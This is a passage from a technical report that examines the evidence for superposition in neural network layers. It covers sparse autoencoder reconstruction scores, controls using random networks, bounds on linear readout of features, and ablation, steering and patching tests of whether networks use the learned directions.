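Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Instead of penalizing the total strength of the latents, they kept a fixed number of the largest ones on each input and set the rest to zero. When they substituted the reconstruction for the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This is a more informative measure than loss recovered, and it shows that the dictionary still missed a great deal. In the same year,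 Anthropic extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that became famous because the model claimed to be the bridge when researchers amplified it.

### Where reconstruction stands in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, using 500 million tokens of web text. Dictionaries with 73,728 directions, about 160 of them active on a typical token, explained 0.852 of the variance at layer 12 and 0.887 at layer 19. These figures were the same to three decimal places for two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK enforces sparsity by keeping the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

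About 0.2% of the dictionary accounts for around 85% of the variation in an activation. The weak claim seems to hold fairly well for Gemma's middle layers, if "closely" allows an error of 11 to 15%.

Dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different directions. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard BatchTopK dictionary with versions that choose latents by the angle between activation and direction, ignoring the activation's length. Reconstruction was the same, but the single latent that best predicted a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review, had an accuracy of 0.667 in the standard dictionary and about 0.81 in the others, averaged over eight datasets. This suggests that the reconstruction score can't identify the right set of directions.

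### How little near-orthogonality proves

The weak claim also says that the directions are nearly at right angles, as random directions in a wide layer already are. For a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 1/√2048, or 0.0221. (For vectors of length 1, the cosine and the dot product are the same.)

One might expect training to spread the directions out better than chance does, but there is almost no room for improvement. Put the dot products of all n directions into an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions live in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all m are equal to n/m, and is therefore at least n²/m. Removing the n ones on the diagonal and averaging over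 the other n(n − 1) entries gives

average of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound. For n = 65,536 and m = 2,048, its square root is 0.0217, so no arrangement of that many directions can have a typical cosine more than 2% below that of random directions. Among the two billion pairs in a random dictionary, the largest cosine would be only about 0.14, or eight degrees from a right angle.

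A dictionary can differ noticeably from a random one only by being less orthogonal, with some directions bunched together. This bunching may be a sign of learned structure, since the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word co-occurrence gave related words neighbouring directions. To support the weak claim, it is therefore enough to show that the sums are sparse and accurate, and that they use more directions than the layer has dimensions. The directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal.

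### How much a large dictionary explains by chance

Gao remarked that a wide enough dictionary could devote one direction to each data point, which limits what even a perfect score could mean. No published dictionary is nearly that wide. Bricken and colleagues had about 61,000 activations for every latent in their largest dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues had about 6,800. Testing on new text would also expose a dictionary that had only memorized its training data, unless the new text repeated much of the old.

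Size helps in a less obvious way, though. Suppose that a layer's activations had no structure at all, and each pointed in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions. A fixed set of 160 directions at right angles would explain 160/2304, or 7%, of the variance. Now draw 73,728 random directions and choose 160 afresh for each activation, taking those with the largest dot products. The chosen ones are the top 0.2%, and their dot products average about λ = 3.17 times the typical size. When one adds up k such directions, the part they share with the activation grows in proportion to k, while their unrelated parts partly cancel and grow only as √k. The best multiple of the sum explains about

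kλ² / (m + kλ²)

of the variance, which is 41% here. A more careful search for the best combination would explain more. So a sparse sum of near-orthogonal directions can account for two fifths of pure noise, and an explained variance needs to be read against that kind of figure, not against zero.

Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated the effect using artificial activations with 100 entries. They built these as sums of directions from a known list of 3,200, with 20 active on average, so the weak claim was true of the data by construction. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. Three of the four reached an explained variance of about 0.67, and the BatchTopK version found 3 of the 3,200 true directions, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The formula above gives 0.61 for 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100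 dimensions, so a score of 0.67 was little better than chance allows for data with no sparse structure.

The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

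The test was severe. The nonlinear decoders that Garg and colleagues describe need a width of about k log(d/k), ignoring constants, which comes to 101 for these numbers, and the layer had 100 dimensions. The features were also independent, unlike those in real text. Still, three standard methods gave mediocre reconstructions of activations that were sparse sums by construction, so a mediocre score on a real network may come from the autoencoder's limitations and not be evidence against the weak claim.

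### Dictionaries that hardly learn

Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which decides which latents are active and how strongly. In another, they froze the encoder and trained the directions. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found real structure in the activations, these restricted versions should score much worse than a fully trained one.

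These results are for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents. The probing column gives the accuracy of the single latent that best predicts a concept (guessing would give 0.5). The editing column comes from a test that swaps some latents for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

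| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within cosine 0.8 of random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 of random start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Directions frozen, drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Directions frozen, drawn uniformly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
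| Encoder frozen, drawn uniformly | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores hardly differed either, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one with tethered directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not sufficient evidence of a meaningful decomposition. They describe this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Shi and colleagues cite the result as a similar warning.

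The first column matters most for the weak claim, and it separates the versions. The fully trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The versions differed on probing in 21 of the 30 comparisons and on editing in 20. At layer 12, uniformly random directions explain 43% of the variance and trained ones explain 85%. The 43% is very close to the 41% calculated for noise, but this is partly a coincidence, since Gemma's activations are not noise. Something about the activations favours particular directions, and training finds directions that exploit it.

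The tethered version is harder to interpret because a cosine of 0.8 leaves training more freedom than Korznikov and colleagues' argument suggests. They calculate that the chance of any random start lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is below one in 10³¹⁵, and they take the tethered version's good score to show that an autoencoder can do well without learning meaningful directions. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start r can be written 0.8r + 0.6v, where training can choose any unit vector v at right angles to r. An overlap of 0.6 with a feature is about 29 times the typical overlap of two random directions in this space. If ten latents shared the same v, their random parts would largely cancel, and their sum would have a cosine of 0.92 with v.

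The table fits this reading. The permitted movement closes 84% of the gap between frozen and fully trained directions, and halving the learned part (a cosine of 0.95 allows 0.31 instead of 0.6) loses nearly ten points. Korznikov and colleagues guess instead that the encoder mostly learns to pick well from a rich set of random directions, but say they have not confirmed this. They argue against features being shared among groups of latents because probes using five latents do nearly as well on the best handicapped dictionaries as on trained ones. At layer 12, however, the tethered dictionary was not among the best on that test, scoring 0.723 against 0.849. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much the tethered directions had learned.

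### Networks that have learned nothing

Freezing the autoencoder tests whether learned directions matter. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a learned network does. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 64 directions per dimension and 32 active latents, and compared the trained model with four variants:

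- the model as it was at the start of its training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that "dog" never looked the same twice.

The trained model and the three randomized ones had broadly similar explained variance and interpretability scores, much closer to each other's than to the control's. In the control, interpretability was near chance and reconstruction was often far worse. The similarity was greatest in the larger models, while in the smallest, random weights lowered the interpretability scores. The loss score didn't help with this comparison, because a model with random weights predicts text very poorly with or without the substitution.

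The contrast with the control suggests that the scores depend more on the input than on training. A trained network's activations are hard to rebuild when its inputs never recur, whereas a random network's activations are easy to rebuild when its input is ordinary text. Heap and colleagues explain the random network's result with a short calculation. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. A random network therefore passes along whatever sparsity its input had. In their toy experiments, a random network with a ReLU also seemed to add some sparsity, since its outputs were easier to rebuild sparsely than its inputs, including when the inputs were noise.

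The most obvious sparsity in a language model's input is that each position holds one token. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its autoencoder had 262,144 latents, enough for five per token. A dictionary with a direction for each token would be a more practical version of Gao's, which has one for each data point. The latents that Heap and colleagues list from the randomized models look like such token directions. One of them, at layer 20, was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", the name of a lighting company.

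Replies to the paper focused on this. In a discussion thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so they inflate the interpretability scores of random networks. The commenter also pointed to a latent that tracks position in the text, which they said would not appear in a random transformer. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are of much lower quality. The thread also quotes a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on their own small model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, as well as latents they could not make sense of, which responded to apparently arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

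Heap and colleagues mostly agree with the critics about the latents themselves. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer. Some of its latents responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe, while the randomized models had almost no latents of this kind. They also mention an earlier experiment in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They claim only that the average scores don't show such differences.

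None of this refutes the weak claim. In a sense the random networks satisfy it, because their activations are approximate sums of a few out of many directions. But the superposition hypothesis was supposed to describe something that networks learn to do because they need room for more features. If a network that has learned nothing fits the description about as well, then fitting it is poor evidence of such learning. A good reconstruction may reflect the sparsity of text.

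### What would refute it

The failure of one autoencoder would not refute the weak claim, since three of the four designs did poorly on data that fitted the claim exactly. Refuting it would take several designs whose error stayed large as the dictionary grew and the number of active latents stayed fixed. That error should also be compared with the error on a control, such as artificial noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If a dictionary trained on the noise did as well at the same sparsity, the activations would have no sparse structure beyond some directions varying more than others. How much error remains in practice, and whether two training runs find the same directions, bears on the completeness claim.

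Heap and colleagues made this kind of comparison between GloVe word vectors and noise matched only in mean and variance. At a given explained variance, the word vectors allowed sparser sums than the noise did, which is consistent with the claim, but the difference was smaller than for artificial data built to contain superposition.

The claim that a layer has more directions than dimensions needs its own test. It would fail if a dictionary no larger than the layer rebuilt the activations as well as a larger one, with as few active latents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* by counting "effective features". They take each latent's share pᵢ of the total strength across a sample of activations, compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and use e^H as the count, so 1,000 equally used latents count as 1,000 and unequal use lowers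 the number. They then divide the count by the number of neurons, and a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. The ratio correlated at 0.94 with the known answer in toy models, and was 1 or below in compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They think this is because the inputs to those tasks are not sparse. The 2022 toy model also stops sharing dimensions when its inputs are not sparse. This part of the weak claim therefore seems to fail in some networks.

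However, the count is informative only if the autoencoder found the right latents. In Smith's example, a layer has six features at right angles in six dimensions, so it has no superposition, but a dictionary that uses its nine combination latents equally gives a ratio of 1.5. Comparing errors avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which latents are real. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the better set of frozen random directions reached an explained variance of 0.57. If training had left the explained variance near that level, that would have been evidence against the claim.

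## Whether feature values can be read back from overlapping directions

Even if a layer's activation vector h were an exact sum of a few known directions, a weighted sum of its entries might not recover how strongly each feature is present. The activations are a linear function of the feature strengths, h = Wf, but with more features than dimensions, no linear map can recover every f from h. Whether the strengths are recoverable depends on how many features are active at once and on the kind of readout.

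### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues store two features in opposite directions along one line, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the readout ReLU(h), which sets negative values to zero, is wrong about feature 1 only when both features are present, which happens with probability p².

The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so the share of variance explained is

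R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

A linear readout has the form ah + b. A larger a brings the reading closer to 1 when feature 1 is alone, but pushes it further below zero when feature 2 is alone. The two cases are equally common, so the best compromise is a = ½, with b = p. At p = 0.05 the readings are 0.55 for feature 1 alone, −0.45 for feature 2 alone, and 0.05 otherwise. The best linear readout explains exactly half the variance in feature 1 at any p. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. A linear probe with a required R² of 0.9 would miss feature 1, although a ReLU recovers it almost perfectly.

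The gap grows with the number of features. The R² values of linear readouts for d uncorrelated features add up to at most m, so their average is at most m/d. This bound is 3% for dictionaries the size of the Gemma ones above.

Many probes, though, are classifiers, which compare the weighted sum with a threshold. In this example, a classifier that labels the feature present whenever h exceeds ½ errs only when both features are on, which is one input in 400 at p = 0.05. The same readout direction therefore gives high accuracy despite its poor R².

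Classifiers can fail too. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a weighted sum of the feature strengths may separate two classes of input when no weighted sum of the activation's entries does. One can check this with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Suppose at most two are active, and the question is whether the strength of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. Consider four inputs:

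- f₁ = 0.6 alone, with activation (0.6, 0). The answer is yes.
- f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 1, with activation (0.1, 0.87). The answer is yes.
- f₁ = 0.6 and f₃ = 1, with activation (0.1, −0.87). The answer is yes.
- f₁ = 0.4 alone, with activation (0.4, 0). The answer is no.

The fourth activation is a weighted average of the other three, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Any linear readout of it is therefore the same weighted average of the other three readouts, so a linear classifier that classifies those three as positive must also classify the fourth as positive. But a decoder that assumes at most two active features recovers every feature's strength exactly in all four cases.

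### Storing and reading can use different vectors

So far the report has mostly read a feature along the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues instead give each feature a storage vector wᵢ and a separate reading vector vᵢ. The reading is then

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over every other feature j,

so the interference depends on how the reading vector for one feature overlaps with the storage vectors of the others. Two features stored 80 degrees apart in a plane interfere if one reads each along its own direction, because cos 80° is 0.17. They don't interfere at all if the reading vector for each is at right angles to the storage vector of the other.

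Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. They start from nearly orthogonal directions, add one long vector to every storage vector and a different long vector to every reading vector, and make the two long vectors nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the original directions. All the storage vectors then point almost the same way, and each is almost at right angles to its own feature's reading vector, but the readings are still accurate. Storage directions therefore don't have to be nearly orthogonal for features to be linearly readable, at least if the vectors can be long. When all the vectors have length close to 1, this construction is impossible, because each feature must be stored and read along nearly the same direction.

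Cunningham and colleagues' sparse autoencoders used one matrix both to compute the latents and to reconstruct the activation. Many later designs learn a separate matrix for each step, and researchers have been unsure which one holds the "true" feature directions. In Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both a storage direction and a reading direction, and the two can differ.

### How much width a linear readout needs

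Suppose that at most k of d features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that one fixed linear map must recover all d strengths with an error below ε, whichever k are active. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the interference is at most kμ, so an overlap of ε/k is small enough. Random directions overlap by at most μ at a width of about 4 log d/μ², so a width of about 4k² log d/ε² is enough. The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features has the same sign.

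Choosing the vectors more carefully helps little. The table of overlaps vᵢ·wⱼ has rank at most m, and Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the layer is too narrow, every sizeable group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Garg and colleagues then use a counting result from graph theory to find one feature that suffers such interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates exactly these k produces an error above ε. This gives their lower bound of about (k²/log k) log(d/k).

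A decoder that exploits sparsity needs much less width. Basis pursuit, the standard example of sparse optimization, finds the list of strengths with the smallest total among all those that would produce h. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every combination exactly at a width of about k log(d/k).

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, questions whether the worst case is the right standard. If the directions are random and the set of active features doesn't depend on them, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) log(2d/δ) then keeps the error of every reading within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k, even though the readout is linear.

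The table gives these widths for a million features. The first two rows omit unknown constants, so only the growth of their values from left to right means much.

| Readout and guarantee | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, every combination: k log(d/k) | 115 | 216 | 921 |
| Linear, every combination, necessary: (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 500 | 1,445 | 20,000 |
| Linear, every combination, sufficient for errors below ½ | 22,100 | 88,400 | 2.2 million |
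| Linear, a given combination, errors below ½ with 99% probability | 1,530 | 3,060 | 15,300 |

Doubling the number of active features from 10 to 20 multiplies the required width by 1.9 if the decoder uses sparse optimization. If the readout is linear and must work for every combination of active features, the necessary width grows by a factor of 2.9 and the sufficient width by a factor of 4. Doubling a layer's width lets it hold about twice as many active features with sparse optimization, but only about 1.4 times as many with this kind of linear readout.

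Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the k = 100 column to argue that a typical language model, with 4,096 dimensions, has ample room for nonlinear recovery and far too little for linear recovery. The argument is only approximate. In their simulations, sparse recovery needed about twice k log(d/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues' lower bound for features with graded strengths applies only under a condition that, for a million features and errors below ½, holds up to k = 36. They state a looser condition for features that are either on or off. The sufficient width of 2.2 million exceeds the number of features, so a layer that wide could give each feature its own dimension.

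Worst-case interference is much larger than typical interference. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 26 of them are active at strength 1, the typical interference in the reading of an absent feature is √26/64, or about 0.08. But if the 26 active features are the ones whose directions lean most towards the absent feature's direction, its reading is about 1.7, higher than the reading of an active feature.

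The feature combinations in real text are neither random nor chosen to make readout fail. Prieto and colleagues' networks stored "December" near "Christmas", which helps a linear readout on ordinary text. Vompa notes that compositional reasoning may require recovering an unusual combination, such as "Christmas in July", where this arrangement doesn't help. Linear readouts should therefore do well on familiar combinations of features and worse on unfamiliar ones.

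### What the network's own layers could read

Readability matters to the superposition hypothesis mostly because later layers have to read the features. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that, for on-or-off features, the offset and any function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, leave the lower bound essentially unchanged. If the neuron's output is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, its weighted sum must be too.

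This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.95, because the two results measure different things. The ReLU reduced the average error by setting negative readings of an absent feature to zero. It did not help distinguish present features from absent ones, because the sign of h already did that when one feature was active, and neither readout could do it when both were.

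The latents of a standard sparse autoencoder have the same limitation, since each is a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Vompa suggests this may be why autoencoders miss features that the network could recover. Other researchers have proved that some setting of a transformer's weights can run iterative sparse decoding across several layers, so a language model could in principle read features that no single neuron can. The proof does not show that training finds such weights.

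A layer with 16,000 neurons computes only 16,000 weighted sums, so it cannot read a million features one by one, even if each is linearly readable. Garg and colleagues take this to suggest that each layer does more than extract individual features. For the use claim, this means later layers could act on most stored features only in groups, or not at all.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe may not be evidence that the network has learned a direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested this on networks that process images. Its argument starts from a known theorem that a wide enough layer of random nonlinear functions contains a linear readout for almost any smooth property of the input. In a simulation with two hidden variables, linear probes read both almost perfectly from an untrained network of width about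 100.

They then drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with people and animals at known positions, and fitted probes to predict 12 position coordinates from the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The probes averaged an R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on the same architecture with random weights. When they tuned the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights, the random network's score rose to 0.66. Training therefore improves the probes' accuracy, but most of that accuracy is available without it.

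To separate the two cases further, Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the activation from the 12 positions, which explained 18% of its variance in the trained model and 2% in the random one. They also fitted probes on one drawing style and applied them to the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one.

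Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the trained model scores well above a random network, but far from one in which the positions make up most of the representation. Superposition also predicts the second half of that conclusion, because if a layer stores thousands of features, any 12 of them should account for a small part of its variance. They acknowledge that their backward measure underrates features stored in sparse or superposed directions. They also found that larger versions of DINOv3 gave better probe scores while the positions explained a smaller share of the variance (0.257 in the smallest, 0.169 in the largest), which is compatible with larger layers storing more besides the positions.

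The readability claim requires only that a simple readout recover the feature's value, so a random network can satisfy it. Random networks can even make new combinations of their inputs readable. A high probe score alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to store a feature. The score needs to be compared with one from an untrained copy of the network.

### Combinations that the probe never saw

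Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether probes still work when familiar features appear in unfamiliar combinations. They generated lists of d feature strengths, at most k of them nonzero, compressed the lists into fewer dimensions, and used each method to predict whether the strength of feature 1 exceeded 0.5. The training data left out certain combinations. With three features, for example, training might pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, a probe can score well there by partly tracking feature 2.

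FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse optimization separately for each activation by repeated small corrections, set the upper limit on performance. Given the true directions, it classified about 97% of the unfamiliar combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the information was in the activations throughout.

The other methods had to learn from data. Linear probes scored 0.83 on unfamiliar combinations in the smaller settings (up to 500 features). A version of FISTA that also learned the directions scored 0.92 there, but at larger sizes it learned poor directions and scored below the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's learned directions and replaced its one-step encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, so they attribute the poor recovery more to the directions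 than to the encoder.

In one of their experiments, with 100 features of which 10 were active, more training data raised the recovery score of the direction-learning version of FISTA from about 0.5 to 0.98, but did not close the gap for autoencoders. That experiment used 47 dimensions, almost exactly the minimum of 2k log(d/k) that their simulations suggest for sparse recovery. A linear readout would probably do better with more dimensions for the same features, but nobody knows how crowded the layers of real language models are.

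The differences between methods were much smaller in their tests on language models. On eight text-classification datasets, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.79% for FISTA with learned directions, 95.62% for linear probes on the raw activations and 94.63% for probes on an autoencoder's latents. In Pythia-70M the corresponding figures were 92.38%, 92.21% and 92.21%. FISTA's advantage over the linear probe is 0.17 points in both models, and in Pythia this is about the size of the probe's standard deviation over three random seeds. These datasets do not test unfamiliar combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so their main finding has been shown only on artificial data.

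### Latents against raw activations

The Gemma figures are part of a longer dispute about whether sparse-autoencoder latents help to detect concepts. If latents correspond to the network's own features, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be more robust than a probe on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared autoencoder probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no text-classification tasks under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Averaged over datasets, logistic regression on the raw activations did better in all four conditions. Autoencoder probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and choosing the best by validation brought no consistent gain.

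*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gave a similar result for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The best detectors were simple statistics of the activations, such as the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing activations to make the model talk about a chosen topic.

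The best-known reply to AxBench on steering is *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which Jørgensen and Hansen call a partial rebuttal. The paper reports that autoencoders can perform about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, if one selects and labels the latents properly. That weakens the case that autoencoders are useless, and it bears on whether directions influence the model's output. It does not address Kantamneni and colleagues' finding, because a latent can be useful for changing a model's output and still be a worse detector than logistic regression.

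*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a different defence. It accepts the negative results on detection, but points out that autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, not to classify texts. Given labelled examples of French text, a supervised probe can use the whole activation, including the 11 to 15% of the variance that the best Gemma autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Autoencoders are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label, because they don't require anyone to name the concepts in advance.

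High detection scores for latents are also hard to interpret. Experimenters usually pick the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then fit a probe to those. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, which is why their frozen random directions scored nearly as well as learned ones.

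Kantamneni and colleagues' result counts against autoencoders but supports linear readability, because the method that performed best, logistic regression on raw activations, is a linear readout with a threshold. The result is little evidence for superposition, however. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so each of the 113 tasks could have its own dimension with no overlap. The concepts tested also already had names and labelled data, and such concepts are probably among the easiest to read.

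### What would refute the readability claim

These results show that linear probe scores are not a valid test of the reconstruction claim or the format claim. Both claims hold exactly in the worked examples and the artificial data, so the results are not evidence against either one.

Because the sum of R² values is limited, a linear readout cannot explain at least 90% of the variance of every feature when a layer has many more uncorrelated features than dimensions. Anyone who claims that these features are all readable must therefore mean that a classifier or a nonlinear readout can recover them, or that the absolute error is small.

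The claim that feature values can be read back is nearly impossible to refute if any readout is allowed. If an activation preserved the words of a sentence in some code, a large enough decoder could recover the words and compute whether the sentence was sarcastic, even if the network had never computed this. The only counterexample would be a pair of inputs that differ in the feature but have the same activation, like the three-feature input that cancels to zero. To be useful, the claim has to limit the readout to something like what the next layer or two could compute.

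With the readout fixed, one could test the claim on more properties than the layer has dimensions, chosen before looking at the network. One would fit the readouts on text that leaves out some combinations of properties, then test them on text that contains those combinations. The claim would fail for that layer if most readouts' errors exceeded the tolerance on the unfamiliar combinations, or if the readouts did no better than the same ones fitted to an untrained copy of the network. If linear readouts failed, that would refute only the linear version, and one would then have to try sparse optimization with the best available directions. If that failed too, the result would still be ambiguous, because in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger simulations sparse optimization failed with learned directions but succeeded with the true ones.

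## Whether the network uses the directions

Researchers can read out a feature that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses a feature's direction, they change the activation along that direction partway through the network, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's meaning.

### Three ways to change a feature

The first test is removal, or ablation. The simplest version subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along the direction w, a vector of length 1:

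h′ = h − (w·h)w

If later layers use a feature for French, removing its direction w should worsen predictions on French text and change little on other text. A positive result can mislead because removal sets the reading along w to 0, which may be an abnormal value. If the reading stays near 5 on every input, setting it to 0 is a large disturbance, even if the network never uses the small variations around 5. Substituting the average reading avoids this problem.

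Removing a feature's direction can also disturb other features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and only feature 2 is active, with strength t. Feature 1 is absent, so removing its direction should change nothing, but it lowers the reading of feature 2 from t to 3t/4. The effect is much smaller in wide layers, where directions overlap less. Removing a sparse-autoencoder latent avoids this problem because it subtracts only the latent's own contribution, which is zero when the latent is off. Setting a latent to zero also gives it a normal value, since latents are off on most inputs.

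The second test is steering, which adds αw to the activation for some chosen strength α. With latents, researchers usually "clamp" the strength c to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen spell out the procedure: compute the reconstruction, edit one strength, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − c)g

where g is the latent's direction. Clamping a latent is therefore the same as adding a multiple of its direction. The use claim predicts that the model will behave as if the feature were present, for example by answering in French.

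Clamping a latent too strongly can also change how active other features appear. Suppose F is the largest strength a latent reaches on real text, and someone clamps it to 10F. Any feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with g then reads F higher, as though it were strongly active too. Even a chance overlap of 0.02, typical for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, adds 0.2F. The change in behaviour may therefore come from features that nobody meant to change, in an activation that no text would produce.

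The third test, patching, swaps in the value from another input. If h₂ is the activation on that input,

h′ = h + (w·h₂ − w·h)w

If the use claim is true, patching in a feature's value from another input should move the output towards the output for that input, to the extent that the feature accounts for the difference between the two outputs. Patching disrupts the network less than steering does, because the new value is one the network actually produces. But the patched activation can still be abnormal, since an activation from English text with a value from French text may not correspond to any text. Some models seem to lay out the days of the week in a circle, and for these one would swap the values in a plane instead of along a line.

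Steering is also a poor way to identify which direction the network uses. Suppose the network stores and reads a feature along r, and a researcher tests a direction w at 60 degrees to it. Steering along w has half the effect of steering along r, but doubling the steering strength α makes up the difference. Removing w reduces the feature's reading by only a quarter, and removal has no strength setting to increase. A direction whose removal eliminates the feature's reading is therefore much more likely to be the right one than a direction that only works for steering.

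### Directions that work but that the network does not use

Pushing a network's activations along a direction can change its behaviour even if later layers don't use that direction in ordinary operation. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and a final matrix turns the last total into a score for each token. Suppose someone adds the row of that matrix that scores the token "baguette" to the residual stream in an early layer. Unless later layers cancel it, the row stays in the stream until the end and makes the model more likely to write "baguette". This would happen even if no early layer ever produced anything along that direction.

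The problem can affect all three tests at once. Consider a layer with two entries, where the first is 1 on French text and 0 on other text, and the second is 0 on every input. Suppose that later layers respond only to the second entry. Whether the text is French then never affects the output. Now let w point halfway between the two entries, w = (1, 1)/√2:

- A probe along w detects French perfectly, reading 0.71 on French text and 0 otherwise.
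- Removing w on French text turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which changes the output.
- Patching the French value into other text turns (0, 0) into (½, ½), which also changes the output.
- Steering along w changes the output too, because w includes the second entry.

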